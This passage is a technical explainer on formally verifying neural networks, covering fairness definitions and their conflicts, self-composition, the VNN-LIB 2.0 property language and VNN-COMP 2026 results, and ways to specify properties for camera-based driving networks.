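Fairness properties concern protected attributes, such as sex or ethnic group, that should not influence a decision. Fairness has many definitions, and a simple network can satisfy some and violate others. Suppose a bank's network approves every applicant who earns at least £32,000, refuses everyone else, and ignores sex.

Individual fairness requires similar people to receive similar treatment:

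for all x and x′, if d(x, x′) ≤ ε, then |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ.

This has the same form as global robustness, but d measures how much two applicants differ in ways that matter for the loan. Whoever chooses d must decide whether a £1,000 difference in income counts for more than one missed payment, and so largely decides what "fair" means. The bank's network violates the property under any reasonable d, because it refuses an applicant who earns £31,999 and approves one who earns £32,000. A score that rises gradually with income could satisfy the property, but the bank must turn that score into a yes or a no, and the abrupt difference returns at whatever threshold it picks.

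Dependency fairness makes the comparison stricter and simpler:

for all x and x′ that differ only in the protected attribute, f assigns the same class to both.

For this criterion, the application has to supply only the list of protected attributes. The bank's network passes, as does any network that never receives the attribute, so Boetius and Leue consider the criterion overly simplistic. Withholding an attribute does not make decisions fair, because other inputs can reveal it. A network that never receives an applicant's ethnic group can still reject everyone from a postcode where most residents belong to one group.

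The definition can also compare people who could not exist. In a hospital's data, changing only the sex of a pregnant patient produces a record of a pregnant man, and the network's output for that record hardly matters. A precondition could exclude such cases, but again only someone who understands the data can write it.

Counterfactual fairness takes into account that a different sex or ethnic group might have changed other facts about a person. It requires that

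for every person x, f(x) = f(x*),

where x* is the same person in an imagined world in which the protected attribute had been different. A causal model, which describes how some attributes influence others, determines x*. Suppose the model implies that a woman who earns £30,000 would have earned £33,000 as a man. The bank's network refuses her but would approve her counterpart, so it violates counterfactual fairness although it ignores sex entirely. With a causal model in which sex has no effect on pay, the same network passes. The result therefore depends on a claim about society that no test of the network can settle, and experts may disagree about it.

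### Fairness between groups

Demographic parity compares groups instead of individuals. It requires that

P(approval | woman) = P(approval | man),

where the probabilities refer to the people who apply. If 40% of the women and 55% of the men who apply earn at least £32,000, the bank's network violates demographic parity. In a town where the two percentages are equal, the identical network satisfies it.

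Demographic parity does not depend on who would repay, but other group criteria do, because they compare errors across groups. The true positive rate is the share of applicants who would repay that are approved, and the false positive rate is the share of applicants who would not repay that are approved. One natural criterion is that both rates should be the same in every group, so that nobody faces a higher risk of a wrong decision because of their group. Another is that approved applicants should be equally likely to repay in every group.

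These two criteria can conflict. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people apply, and that 50% of group A and 20% of group B would repay. In both groups, the network has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 500 | 200 |
| Would repay, and the network approves | 400 | 160 |
| Would not repay, and the network approves | 100 | 160 |
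| Share of approvals that are correct | 80% | 50% |
| Share of all applicants approved | 50% | 32% |

The error rates are equal, but 80% of approved applicants in group A would repay, compared with only 50% in group B. The network could raise group B's figure to 80% by approving 40 instead of 160 of the people who would not repay. This would lower the group's false positive rate from 20% to 5%, so the error rates would no longer match. It would also reduce the share of applicants approved in group B to 20%, further from the 50% in group A. Demographic parity would require 500 approvals in group B. Only 200 people in that group would repay, so at most 40% of those approvals could be correct.

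The conflict does not depend on these particular numbers. If p is the share of a group that would repay, t the true positive rate and q the false positive rate, the share of approvals that are correct is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)q).

If t and q are fixed and above zero, this share rises with p. Two groups with different p therefore cannot have the same t, the same q and equally reliable approvals. Alexandra Chouldechova proved a result of this kind for yes-or-no predictions, and Jon Kleinberg and his co-authors proved one for risk scores. In both cases, the criteria are compatible if the groups have the same base rate, p, or the predictions are perfect.

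Training a better network can shrink the conflict but rarely removes it, so a specification that requires all of these criteria will usually be impossible to meet. Someone has to choose between them, and the choice depends on what harm a wrong decision does and who suffers it. The base rates also need checking. A bank doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid, and if it treated a group unfairly in the past, its records may give the wrong value of p.

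### Running copies side by side

To check monotonicity or dependency fairness with an ordinary verifier, Boetius and Leue build a larger network around copies of the original one, a technique called self-composition. A small network at the front takes numbers from fixed ranges and produces the inputs to compare. Each copy processes one of these inputs. A small network at the end combines the inputs and outputs into a single number, which is at least 0 exactly when the inputs and outputs satisfy the requirement. The verifier then only has to prove that this number is never negative. The two added networks need no training, because Boetius and Leue construct them to express the conditions exactly.

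For example, we can check that f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1) never decreases between −2 and 2. The larger network takes any two numbers a and b from this range and sorts them with one extra ReLU, r = max(0, a − b). The smaller number is x = a − r and the larger is x′ = b + r. If a = 1 and b = 0, then r = 1, x = 0 and x′ = 1. One copy of f processes x, the other processes x′, and the larger network outputs f(x′) − f(x).

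To prove that this output is never negative, we consider whether the ReLU in each copy is on. If both are on, the difference is 2(x′ − x), which is at least 0 because x′ is at least as large as x. If both are off, the difference is 0. If only the second is on, f(x) is 0 and f(x′) is positive, so the difference is positive. The first cannot be on alone, because x is not larger than x′.

A verifier that calculates a separate range for each copy cannot find this proof. It establishes only that each output lies between 0 and 5, which allows a difference as low as −5. Dividing the inputs into smaller ranges helps less than usual. If x and x′ both lie between 1 and 1.1, both outputs lie between 3 and 3.2, and the lower bound on the difference is −0.2. Narrower ranges bring the bound closer to 0, but it never reaches 0. The verifier has to keep track of how the two copies are related.

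People used to make this harder by merging the copies into a single network file before running the verifier. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, object that merging prevents tools from sharing bounds between the copies, and that the merged file is not the one developers deploy. Their new version of the property language lets users declare that two networks are equal, so tools can treat them as copies from the start.

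Each added copy of the network makes verification take more computation. Boetius and Leue's version of dependency fairness uses one copy for each value of the protected attribute, so an attribute with five values would need five copies, or 1,500 ReLUs for a network the size of an ACAS Xu one. It takes less computation to compare the first value with each of the other four in turn, using four checks with two copies each. If the class doesn't change in any check, it is the same for all five values, unless two classes tie for the highest score.

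Boetius and Leue left experiments with their method to future work, so they do not measure how much computation it needs. They report that in 2017 researchers found global robustness infeasible to verify with the tools of the time, but that specialised methods have since verified both global robustness and a fairness property. They suggest this may be because trained networks use far fewer on-off patterns than the worst case allows.

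Demographic parity does not fit this method, because no fixed number of copies of the network can determine an approval rate. The method also treats all inputs in the permitted ranges alike, whereas an approval rate depends on how common each kind of applicant is. For a complete list of applicants, one can run the network on everyone and count the approvals. For future applicants, one has to make an assumption about who will apply, and the answer is usually an estimate.

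### Verifying fairness in practice

Tumlin and colleagues include a fairness checker, FairNNV, in their verification tool and apply it to credit approval and loan risk. FairNNV checks continuous regions of inputs, whereas an ordinary fairness audit examines a finite set of recorded applicants. It reports a Verified Fairness score, the percentage of applicants for whom it could certify the fairness property.

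Suppose a network scores 90% on 100 of a bank's applicants. The score does not distinguish counterexamples from undecided cases, so the network may not be treating all of the other 10 applicants unfairly. A report would be more useful if it gave the numbers of proofs, counterexamples and undecided cases separately. Whether 90% of the bank's customers are safe from discrimination also depends on how well the 100 applicants represent them.

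The same name can also refer to different properties. Tumlin and colleagues say that FairNNV verifies counterfactual fairness, which they describe as predictions staying the same when sensitive attributes change. Their description doesn't include a causal model. If the tool changes only the sensitive attribute, it checks what Boetius and Leue call dependency fairness, and the bank's £32,000 rule would pass. The rule could fail under the causal definition of counterfactual fairness that Seshia and colleagues give.

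### Two new ACAS Xu benchmarks

The 2026 competition included two benchmarks, "isomorphic_acasxu" and "monotonic_acasxu", that apply properties of this kind to the ACAS Xu networks. Each contains 50 problems, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds. The organisers had not received a description of either benchmark when they wrote their report, so the only evidence of what the problems test is the benchmarks' names, sizes and results.

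"Isomorphic" probably refers to an option in the new property language that lets users declare one network "isomorphic-to" another. The word suggests two networks with the same structure but possibly different constants, such as an original and a rounded or retrained version. The task would then be to check whether the two give the same or nearly the same scores. The benchmark lists 50 networks, while ACAS Xu has 45, so at least some must be copies or altered versions.

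The tool α,β-CROWN, which won the competition, proved 46 of these properties and found counterexamples to the other 4. Only three other tools solved any. Their results suggest how much harder the comparison is than an ordinary ACAS Xu property:

| Tool | Ordinary ACAS Xu problems solved | "Isomorphic" problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 186 of 186 | 50 of 50 |
| PyRAT | 186 of 186 | 40 of 50 |
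| Vibecheck | 186 of 186 | 38 of 50 |
| CORA | 184 of 186 | 32 of 50 |

The two sets of problems may differ in other ways, and developers have had years to improve the tools on the ordinary ones. PyRAT's developers credit their results on the new kinds of problem to a method that tracks relations between inputs and between networks. The example with two copies of f suggests that such a method would help.

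More surprisingly, four tools found counterexamples to all 50 properties in the "monotonic" benchmark, and a fifth found counterexamples to 47. The networks may have a fault that the original ten properties missed. For instance, one would expect the score for "clear of conflict" to fall as the intruder gets farther away, since the network advises the action with the lowest score. But a network that approximates a table is likely to have small bumps in its scores, and a single bump violates strict monotonicity even if it never changes the advice.

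The properties themselves could also be wrong. The intruder's direction runs from −π to π, and both ends mean "directly behind", so a sensible score has the same value at both. If the score also never decreases in between, it must be constant. Requiring monotonicity over the full range would therefore prevent the score from depending on the intruder's direction at all. Deciding between these explanations requires the formulas and someone who knows how the advice should change, as it did for the 35 violations of property 2.

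Because every answer was a counterexample, the benchmark also gives no evidence that the tools can prove monotonicity when it holds. By contrast, α,β-CROWN proved all 194 problems in the database benchmark, which include monotonicity properties alongside limits on the prediction error.

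## How is a property written so that a verifier can check it?

A verifier takes two files. One holds the trained network, usually in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a format that most machine learning software can export. The other holds the property, for which VNN-LIB is the standard language. In this file, ACAS Xu rules and robustness requirements are both written as bounds on the inputs and comparisons between the outputs.

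Early verifiers had no common language for properties. The Reluplex developers wrote the ten ACAS Xu properties into their tool's code, and other teams invented their own formats. *DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) examined 13 verifiers and 19 sets of test problems, counting a pairing as working if the verifier could run on the problems, whether or not it solved them. Of the 223 pairings that could have worked, only 68 worked without conversion. The paper's conversion tool raised the number to 166.

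### A query describes a counterexample

A VNN-LIB file lists conditions, and the verifier searches for a single input that meets all of them. Because the file contains no "for every", people write a property as a description of a counterexample, with the precondition unchanged and the postcondition negated. Cordeiro and colleagues consider it a defect that people have to do this negation by hand.

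The verifier then gives one of two definite answers. "Sat", short for satisfiable, means that some input meets the conditions, so the property is false. "Unsat" means that no input does, so the property is proved.

The network f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1) has the property that its output is at least 1 whenever x is between 0 and 1. The query for this property has three conditions: x is at least 0, x is at most 1, and the output is less than 1. No input meets all three, so the verifier answers "unsat". For the false property that the output is at most 2 over the same range, the third condition becomes "the output is greater than 2". The verifier can then answer "sat" and return the counterexample x = 0.75.

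### ACAS Xu property 3 as a query

Property 3 forbids "clear of conflict" when a nearby intruder is straight ahead and flying towards one's own aircraft. With line numbers added, the conditions of its query are:

```
 1  (assert (>= X_0 1500))
 2  (assert (<= X_0 1800))
 3  (assert (>= X_1 -0.06))
 4  (assert (<= X_1 0.06))
 5  (assert (>= X_2 3.10))
 6  (assert (<= X_2 3.141593))
 7  (assert (>= X_3 980))
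 8  (assert (<= X_3 1200))
 9  (assert (>= X_4 960))
10  (assert (<= X_4 1200))
11  (assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))
12  (assert (<= Y_0 Y_2))
13  (assert (<= Y_0 Y_3))
14  (assert (<= Y_0 Y_4))
```

X_0 to X_4 are the network's five inputs, and Y_0 to Y_4 are its five scores. The comparison sign comes before the two terms it compares, so line 1 means X_0 is at least 1,500.

Lines 1 to 10 are the precondition, with two lines for each input: the intruder's distance, direction and heading, then the speeds of one's own aircraft and the intruder. The property sets only lower limits for the heading and the speeds. The upper limits in lines 6, 8 and 10 are the maximum values the developers built the network to handle. Without them, the verifier could return a "counterexample" in which an aircraft flies at an impossible speed.

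The last four lines are the negated postcondition. Y_0 is the score for "clear of conflict", and the other four scores are for weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The action with the lowest score is chosen, so "clear of conflict" can be chosen only if its score is no higher than any of the others. All four comparisons must hold for the same input, so the violation is a conjunction (conditions joined by "and"). A tie for the lowest score also counts as a violation.

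The numbers here are in feet, radians and feet per second to make them readable. A real file contains rescaled values because the ACAS Xu networks take rescaled inputs. The conversion can also introduce errors.

### Local robustness as a query

Consider a tiny picture with two pixels, whose values are 0.5 and 0.8, and a classifier with three classes. The first class is correct, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. If each pixel may change by up to 0.1, the query is:

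```
1  (assert (>= X_0 0.4))
2  (assert (<= X_0 0.6))
3  (assert (>= X_1 0.7))
4  (assert (<= X_1 0.9))
5  (assert (or (>= Y_1 Y_0) (>= Y_2 Y_0)))
```

Lines 1 to 4 describe every picture within an L∞ distance of 0.1 from the original. Line 5 describes a wrong or tied prediction, in which the second or third class scores at least as high as the first. Either condition is enough to violate robustness, so line 5 joins them with "or", which makes it a disjunction. For a classifier with 200 classes, line 5 would have 199 conditions.

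Whether a violation is a conjunction or a disjunction has nothing to do with whether the property is general or application-specific. Property 3 forbids one answer, and the network gives that answer only if it beats all the others. Robustness demands one answer, which fails as soon as any other catches up. ACAS Xu property 5 comes from aviation but demands "strong right", so its violation is a disjunction too:

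```
(assert (or (<= Y_0 Y_4) (<= Y_1 Y_4) (<= Y_2 Y_4) (<= Y_3 Y_4)))
```

Confusing "and" with "or" can produce a false proof. If someone splits line 5 of the robustness query into two separate assertions, the verifier searches for a picture on which both wrong classes score at least as high as the correct one. A picture on which the correct class scores 0.4 and the wrong classes score 0.5 and 0.1 gets the wrong label but does not meet both conditions, so the verifier could return "unsat" for a network that is not robust.

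The opposite mistake does less harm. If someone joined the last four lines of property 3 with "or", the query would match any input where "clear of conflict" scores no higher than at least one other action. The verifier would probably find such an input quickly, and anyone who ran the network on it could see that the advice was acceptable. A mistake that produces "unsat" is harder to notice because there is no input to check. Swapping 1,500 and 1,800 in the first two lines would also produce "unsat" for every network, since no distance is at least 1,800 and at most 1,500.

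### What was wrong with version 1.0

The two queries above are short because the networks have few inputs. A picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so its bounds alone take 1,568 comparisons. Cordeiro and colleagues print part of a similar file and report that it needs a couple of thousand lines for a definition that takes one line in mathematics. The largest image network in the 2026 competition takes 150,528 numbers, so its bounds need over 300,000 comparisons, which is too many for anyone to proofread.

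VNN-LIB 1.0 also had more basic faults, which Roy and colleagues set out in their paper on its successor:

- A query could refer to only one network, with one input and one output, and could apply it only once.
- Nobody had defined the grammar formally. Developers wrote their own programs to read the files, and these accepted incompatible variants of the language.
- The files had no number types. A user could not specify whether the verifier should treat the network's numbers as exact or as the rounded numbers that a computer uses.
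- The language had no formal semantics, a definition of which mathematical problem each file stands for. Without one, nobody can prove that a verifier reads the files correctly or that another program writes them correctly.

Specialists disagree about what version 1.0 can express. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) write in *The CAISAR Platform* that it allows only conjunctions, whereas Ladner and colleagues report that competition files combine conjunctions with disjunctions. Ladner and colleagues also say that version 1.0 could not express linear arithmetic, but according to Roy and colleagues, it has the same arithmetic operations as version 2.0. Version 1.0 has no official grammar, so each description may fit what some of the tools accepted.

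The ONNX format has a similar weakness. Its documentation defines convolution, the main operation in most image networks, in one sentence that doesn't explain how to compute the output. Cordeiro and colleagues quote it: "The convolution operator consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". (A tensor is a list or table of numbers, with any number of dimensions.)

### Moving part of the property into the network

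When a property could not be expressed in version 1.0, people often moved the difficult part into the network. For example, the property in the competition's power-grid benchmark limits how far a predicted solution may violate the grid's physical constraints. Calculating the violation requires sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB does not have. The benchmark's developers therefore added a second component to the network that calculates the violation, so the query only has to compare an output with a threshold.

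The LinearizeNN benchmark tests how well a set of simple linear formulas approximates a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The property requires the network's output to stay within a margin of the formula's result. That result depends on the input, so the postcondition must involve both the input and the output. The developers therefore added a connection that carries the input values past the network to its end, and a final layer that evaluates the linear formula.

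For example, suppose a network has one input x, and its output f(x) must stay within 0.1 of 2x + 1. The enlarged network outputs z = f(x) − 2x − 1, so the postcondition becomes "z is between −0.1 and 0.1", which involves only an output. It is violated when z is below −0.1 or above 0.1.

Some verifiers also could not handle a condition that mixes inputs and outputs, whatever language it was written in. Daggitt and colleagues explained in 2022 that tools based on ranges had this limitation because they calculate which region of outputs a region of inputs leads to. They therefore chose the verifier Marabou for a car controller whose output, plus twice the current sensor reading and minus the previous reading, had to stay strictly between −1.25 and 1.25. They translated the requirement into two Marabou queries, one for values that are too high and one for values that are too low. The property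 holds only if both queries return "unsat".

Shriver and colleagues automated a more general version of the trick. In their example, whenever a clothing classifier labels a picture "coat", its score for "pullover" must not be lower than its score for "sneaker". Their tool adds layers to the network that sort its outputs into violations and non-violations. This turns the rule into a robustness property of the enlarged network, so a verifier built only for robustness can check it.

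These additions let existing tools check new properties, but they make the result harder to review. The power-grid query contains a threshold, and a reader has to inspect the network's extra layers to find out what the threshold limits. A wrong sign in those layers would change the property without changing the query. The verified network also differs from the one in use, so someone has to check that, apart from the additions, it is an exact copy.

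### Version 2.0

Roy and colleagues published the foundations of VNN-LIB 2.0 in May 2026. A query in the new version starts with the version number, then declares one or more networks, and ends with assertions like those in version 1.0. The following example, which leaves out the version line, checks that f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1) never decreases between −2 and 2:

```
 1  (declare-network f
 2    (declare-input A real [])
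 3    (declare-output B real []))
 4  (declare-network g
 5    (equal-to f)
 6    (declare-input C real [])
 7    (declare-output D real []))
 8  (assert (>= A -2.0))
 9  (assert (<= C 2.0))
10  (assert (<= A C))
11  (assert (> B D))
```

Lines 1 to 3 introduce a network f with input A and output B. The brackets give the size of each tensor, and empty brackets mean a single number. Lines 4 to 7 introduce a second network, g, and line 5 declares that it is the same as f. Lines 8 to 10 keep both inputs between −2 and 2, with A no larger than g's input. Line 11 describes the violation, in which the smaller input gives the larger output, so the verifier should return "unsat".

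Line 10 replaces the extra ReLU that sorted the inputs in the merged network, so users no longer have to merge the copies. If the second network is a retrained or rounded version of the first, a user can declare it "isomorphic-to" the first instead. With either declaration, a verifier can reuse results about one network when it analyses the other.

A network may now have several inputs and outputs. In one example from Roy and colleagues, a network takes a picture and ten numbers that describe it, and returns an object's position and scores for 1,000 classes. Queries can also set conditions on the intermediate results of a network's hidden layers. This could help someone constrain how one part of a network encodes a picture before another part decodes it.

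A query with a condition on a hidden layer can break when a developer exports the network again, because the condition has to use the name from the ONNX file, which the new export may change. Input and output names in a query don't have to match those in the file, so renaming them there doesn't affect the query.

Every input and output has a type, such as a 32-bit floating-point number or a 32-bit integer. The typing rules are strict, so a query may not add a 16-bit number to a 32-bit one, even where this would be harmless. The special type "real", used in the example above, lets the verifier calculate as if the network used exact numbers. Most existing tools do this anyway and may miss rounding errors as a result, but using the "real" type makes the assumption explicit in the query.

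Roy and colleagues also needed a precise language that could work with ONNX, which has no formal semantics and changes with every release. Their solution is a "network theory", a list of everything VNN-LIB needs from a network format, including which number types exist, what counts as a network, how to refer to its intermediate results, and which mathematical function each network computes. VNN-LIB 2.0 defines the meaning of a query in terms of this list, without referring to ONNX. When a new ONNX release adds a number type, someone has to update the network theory for ONNX, but the query language stays the same.

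The separation is useful, but it does not supply the missing definitions. The meaning of a query is only as precise as the network theory behind it, and a complete theory for ONNX would have to define convolution and every other operation exactly. A working group began defining a subset of these operations in 2024 and had not announced a release date when Roy and colleagues wrote their paper. They checked the definitions of VNN-LIB 2.0 in Agda, a program for writing machine-checked proofs. This is good evidence that the definitions are consistent, but it doesn't show that any verifier follows them.

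### The first competition with version 2.0

VNN-COMP 2026 was the first competition to include the new language. All 24 benchmarks in its main part came in versions 1.0 and 2.0, and Ladner and colleagues report that the tools could handle most of the version 2.0 files. When a tool did not recognise something in a version 2.0 file, it used the version 1.0 file instead. The organisers want to use only version 2.0 from 2027.

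The main benchmarks all exist in version 1.0 too, so success on them shows mainly that a tool can read the new grammar. The new features matter more in the four benchmarks that exist only in version 2.0. Two of these are the "isomorphic" and "monotonic" ACAS Xu benchmarks. Judging by their names, the third concerns a cruise control with non-linear conditions and the fourth a network with several kinds of input. The four contain 200 of the competition's 3,618 problems (less than 6%), and only six of the 13 tools scored any points in the part of the competition that included them.

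This slow start is partly by design. Under version 2.0, a verifier can report which features it supports, so its developers can adopt the new grammar first and add support for multiple networks or hidden layers later.

### DNNP, CAISAR and Vehicle

Version 2.0 did not make robustness files much shorter, since they must still bound every pixel separately. Three other languages let people write a property much as they would in mathematics, and a program then produces the long queries. DNNP, from Shriver and colleagues, extends Python. CAISAR uses WhyML, a language for verifying ordinary programs. Vehicle, from Daggitt and colleagues, has its own language.

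Suppose x is a picture from a data set, and every valid picture z near x should get the right label. In outline, the three versions are:

```
DNNP:     Forall(z, Implies(valid & near, argmax(N(z)) == argmax(N(x))))

CAISAR:   forall z. valid z -> near x z ->
            forall j. j <> label -> (N @@ z)[label] .>= (N @@ z)[j]

Vehicle:  forall z . valid z and near x z =>
            (forall j . j != label => N z ! label > N z ! j)
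```

Here, "valid" means that each pixel is within the permitted range, "near" means that each pixel is within ε of its value in x, and "argmax" picks the class with the highest score. All three versions contain an explicit "for all", and none requires the user to negate anything.

The versions are not equivalent, however. The DNNP property compares the label of z with the label the network gives to x. If the network labels a coat and every similar picture as a dress, the property holds. The CAISAR and Vehicle versions take the correct label from the data set, so the same network fails. The last two differ when scores are equal, because a tie for first place satisfies ≥ but not >. Ties are rare, but the choice between ≥ and > also affects the translation. The negation of ≥ is a strict inequality, and the developer of Agate, a tool in the 2026 competition, reports that it could not yet read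 those.

| | DNNP | CAISAR | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers | "for all" | "for all" and "exists" | "for all" and "exists" |
| Link to a data set | any data that Python can load | a table of examples in a file | a declared data set, supplied later |
| Pictures covered by the example | one, chosen by its number | all in the data set | all, with a separate result for each |
| Reuse of definitions | named expressions | conditions and functions that take arguments | functions that take arguments, including other functions |
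| Size of a picture | not declared | a condition in the formula | part of the picture's type |

Cordeiro and colleagues say that DNNP lacks quantifiers, but its grammar includes "Forall", and the example by Shriver and colleagues uses it. They may have meant that it lacks "exists", which doesn't appear in the published part of the grammar. They conclude that CAISAR and Vehicle solve the problems of VNN-LIB. At least three of them helped develop one of these two languages, so their assessment isn't independent, although the examples support much of it.

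Linking a property to a data set saves the most work. DNNP can load pictures with the same Python code that the developers used for training, which reduces the risk that pictures are prepared differently for verification. In Vehicle, the user declares the types of the network, the data set and ε, but supplies the files and the value of ε only when running the program. The same specification can then be used for a retrained network or a different data set.

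Reusable definitions make a specification easier to review. In CAISAR and Vehicle, a user can define "near" once, for any two pictures, and use it in every property. DNNP permits only imports and assignments before the formula. An assignment can name the condition that z lies between 0 and 1 "valid", but that condition applies only to the picture z.

Types catch some mistakes before verification starts. In Vehicle, a 28 by 28 pixel image has a different type from a 32 by 32 one, so Vehicle rejects a property that uses one where the other is expected. CAISAR's types do not include the length of a list, so anyone writing a property that compares two images has to add a condition that they have the same length.

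Each language also has its own advantages. CAISAR can apply one network to the output of another and can pass a property to nine verifiers. Like the tool by Shriver and colleagues, it moves parts of a property into the network when a verifier requires this, so users don't have to build the extra layers themselves. Vehicle works with far fewer verifiers, but it can turn the same text into a training objective and into Agda definitions. Daggitt and colleagues point out that developers otherwise write a property once for each kind of tool and judge informally whether the versions agree. Vehicle also lets developers write limits in real units. In the car example, the network takes sensor readings rescaled from the range −4 to 4 metres to the range 0 to 1. An engineer can write 3.25 metres, and Vehicle converts this to the network input 0.90625.

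With any of the three, users have to trust another program to translate the property correctly. A translation error could produce a query for a different property, and few people would notice the error among thousands of lines. The formal semantics of VNN-LIB 2.0 should make it possible to prove such translations correct, which was impossible while the target language had no exact meaning.

### What still cannot be expressed

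A VNN-LIB query can only describe an input whose existence would refute the property. Some reasonable requirements cannot be refuted by a single input. For example, an engineer might want a guarantee that for every direction an intruder can come from, there is some distance at which the network advises "clear of conflict". To refute this, a verifier would have to find a direction for which no distance produces that advice. CAISAR's grammar includes both "for all" and "exists", so a user can write this requirement, but the requirement does not translate directly into a VNN-LIB query.

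The engineer can instead choose a stronger property, for example that the network advises "clear of conflict" at 50,000 feet whatever the direction. This is an ordinary property, and proving it would also prove the original one. If the stronger property is false, the original could still be true.

A query also cannot express probabilities, which rules out demographic parity. It cannot express requirements on drives or flights of unlimited length either, because it has to list every run of the network.

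The arithmetic is still limited to addition, subtraction and multiplication. Multiplication is enough to limit a Euclidean distance, by comparing the sum of the squared changes with ε², if the verifier supports such conditions. Sines and cosines are missing, so the power-grid benchmark would still need its extra layers under version 2.0. Roy and colleagues have received proposals to add derivatives, which measure how fast an output changes with an input, and a common format for proofs that another program could check.

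None of these extensions would help with a precondition such as "the picture shows a pedestrian", because nobody knows how to write it as a condition on the input numbers.

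## Where does a property come from when its inputs cannot be described by formulas?

A network that steers a car should never suggest a sharp left turn when the road bends sharply to the right. In 2020, Cheng, Huang and colleagues used this rule in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* to explain why camera networks are hard to verify. The postcondition is easy to write as a limit on the steering output. The precondition would have to identify every image of a right-hand bend by its pixel values, in any weather or light, even when traffic hides the lane markings. Without the precondition, the rule would forbid sharp left turns even in left-hand bends.

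*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) makes the same point about the rule that a car must brake at a stop sign. Cheng and colleagues observe that researchers therefore mostly check camera networks for properties that don't require describing a set of pictures, such as local robustness. Several groups have looked for a substitute for the missing formula.

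### Labelled examples

Application rules can also be defined on the small regions used for local robustness. For example, a person labels a picture as a right-hand bend, and the property forbids a sharp left turn for every picture within distance ε of it. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) calls this approach "data as specification".

However, the regions are tiny. Geng and colleagues measured the distances between pictures of the same digit in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. For every digit, even the two most similar pictures were clearly more than 0.05 apart in L∞ distance, and 0.05 was the largest ε in the 2021 verification competition. Someone could prove robustness around every training picture without proving anything about new pictures from the same source. Geng and colleagues found that 0% of test pictures fell inside such regions.

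A larger ε does not solve this, because the network starts to make mistakes before the regions reach the next real picture. In one of their examples, the network labels an altered picture of a 1 as an 8 at a distance of 0.2, while a real test picture of a 1 lies much farther away.

### A second network that recognises the condition

Xie and colleagues replace the missing formula with a specification network, which they train for one narrow task such as recognising stop signs. If g is this network and f is the network that drives the car, the rule becomes

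for every picture x, if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

This statement is precise even though nobody has defined a stop sign, because a trained network is an exact mathematical function. The verifier searches for a picture on which g outputs "yes" and f does not output "decelerate". Xie and colleagues built such a verifier by extending an existing one, Marabou, without substantial changes to its core.

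They tested the idea on very small networks for handwritten digits and German traffic signs, with the sign images shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. One rule required the main network to output a class whenever the specification network recognised that class. All the traffic-sign networks satisfied this rule, but the digit networks violated it in every case except one, in which the verifier ran out of time.

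Xie and colleagues think the low resolution of the traffic signs explains the difference. Another possibility is that a specification network never outputs "yes". No picture would then meet the rule's precondition, so every main network would satisfy the rule trivially. These specification networks had only three hidden layers of five units each, so it would be worth checking that each one outputs "yes" on some real signs.

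A specification network can also keep the search for counterexamples away from meaningless images. Xie and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs familiar kinds of images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a small reconstruction error can serve as the precondition that an input looks like the training data. They checked a rule about the confidence of digit classifiers with and without this precondition. Without it, the counterexamples were often random noise, and none resembled a real digit. The examples they show with the precondition look much more like handwriting, which makes them more useful to a developer.

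### Reading the condition from inside the network

Full-size camera pictures have far more pixels than these, and Cheng and colleagues avoid processing the pictures during verification. They studied a network from Audi that takes a picture and outputs the next point a car should drive to and the direction it should face. They attached a small classifier, the characterizer, to one of the network's last layers. People labelled training pictures by whether the road bent to the right, and the characterizer learned to predict the label from the numbers in that layer.

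The verifier then leaves out everything before the layer and checks whether any set of numbers in the layer makes the characterizer output "right bend" while the remaining layers output "far left". If no such numbers exist, no picture can produce them, so the rule holds for every picture that the characterizer classifies as a right bend.

The proof needs limits on the units' outputs. Limits calculated from all possible pixel values allow pictures without any texture, which experts reject as counterexamples. Cheng and colleagues instead recorded the values that occurred on the training data. If one unit's output ranged from −0.1 to 0.6, the proof assumes that it stays in this range. They also recorded the differences between neighbouring units, because separate ranges for each unit were often too loose. While the car is driving, a monitor raises a warning when a value leaves its range, because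 the proof no longer applies.

Under these assumptions, they proved that the network never suggests steering far to the left in a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight in such a bend, and they suspect a flaw in the network itself. For some other conditions, such as traffic in the next lane, the characterizer did little better than chance. Late layers tend to keep only the information needed for the output, so it may no longer be possible to tell from them whether other cars are present.

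This loss of information is more dangerous than a failed training run. Suppose the network mistakes a bend, half hidden by a lorry, for a straight road, and its late layer contains the same numbers for both. The characterizer receives only those numbers, so it must also classify the bend as a straight road. The proof then leaves out the pictures on which the network is most likely to steer wrongly. A separate specification network that reads the original picture doesn't have this weakness, but the verifier then has to go back to analysing all the pixels.

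### Generating pictures from a description

One can also start from the scene instead of the picture. Seshia and colleagues , who would rather compare scenes than pixels, describe each scene by a list of variables s and turn it into a picture R(s). They define semantic robustness as

for all scenes s and s′, if s is similar to s′, then f(R(s)) is similar to f(R(s′)).

The definition must allow the output to change gradually, or it has the same problem as global robustness of labels. Seshia and colleagues do not specify how to choose the variables and the rendering procedure.

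A generative model, a network that learns to produce pictures, can serve as R. Suppose its inputs are the distance to the car ahead and four numbers that control incidental details such as colour and lighting. The rule "brake when the car ahead is 5 to 15 metres away" then needs only two bounds on the distance and two on each of the other four numbers. A verifier can treat the generator followed by the braking network as one network with five inputs. If a generator of handwritten digits has a variable for shear, which slants the digit sideways, bounds on that variable let us specify that the label must stay the same up to a certain slant.

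A counterexample comes with a distance and a picture, so an engineer can check whether the picture shows a car at that distance. If it shows a car 30 metres away, the generator is wrong and the braking network may be fine. Gaps in what the generator produces are harder to notice. If it was trained only on pictures taken in dry weather, a proof for all its outputs does not cover rain, even though the precondition "5 to 15 metres" does not exclude rain.

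### Patterns of active neurons

Geng and colleagues describe the inputs by how they activate the network being verified. Pictures of the same digit tend to switch the same ReLU units on and off. A neural activation pattern specifies which units must be on and which must be off, and leaves the rest free. The precondition is that the picture follows the pattern.

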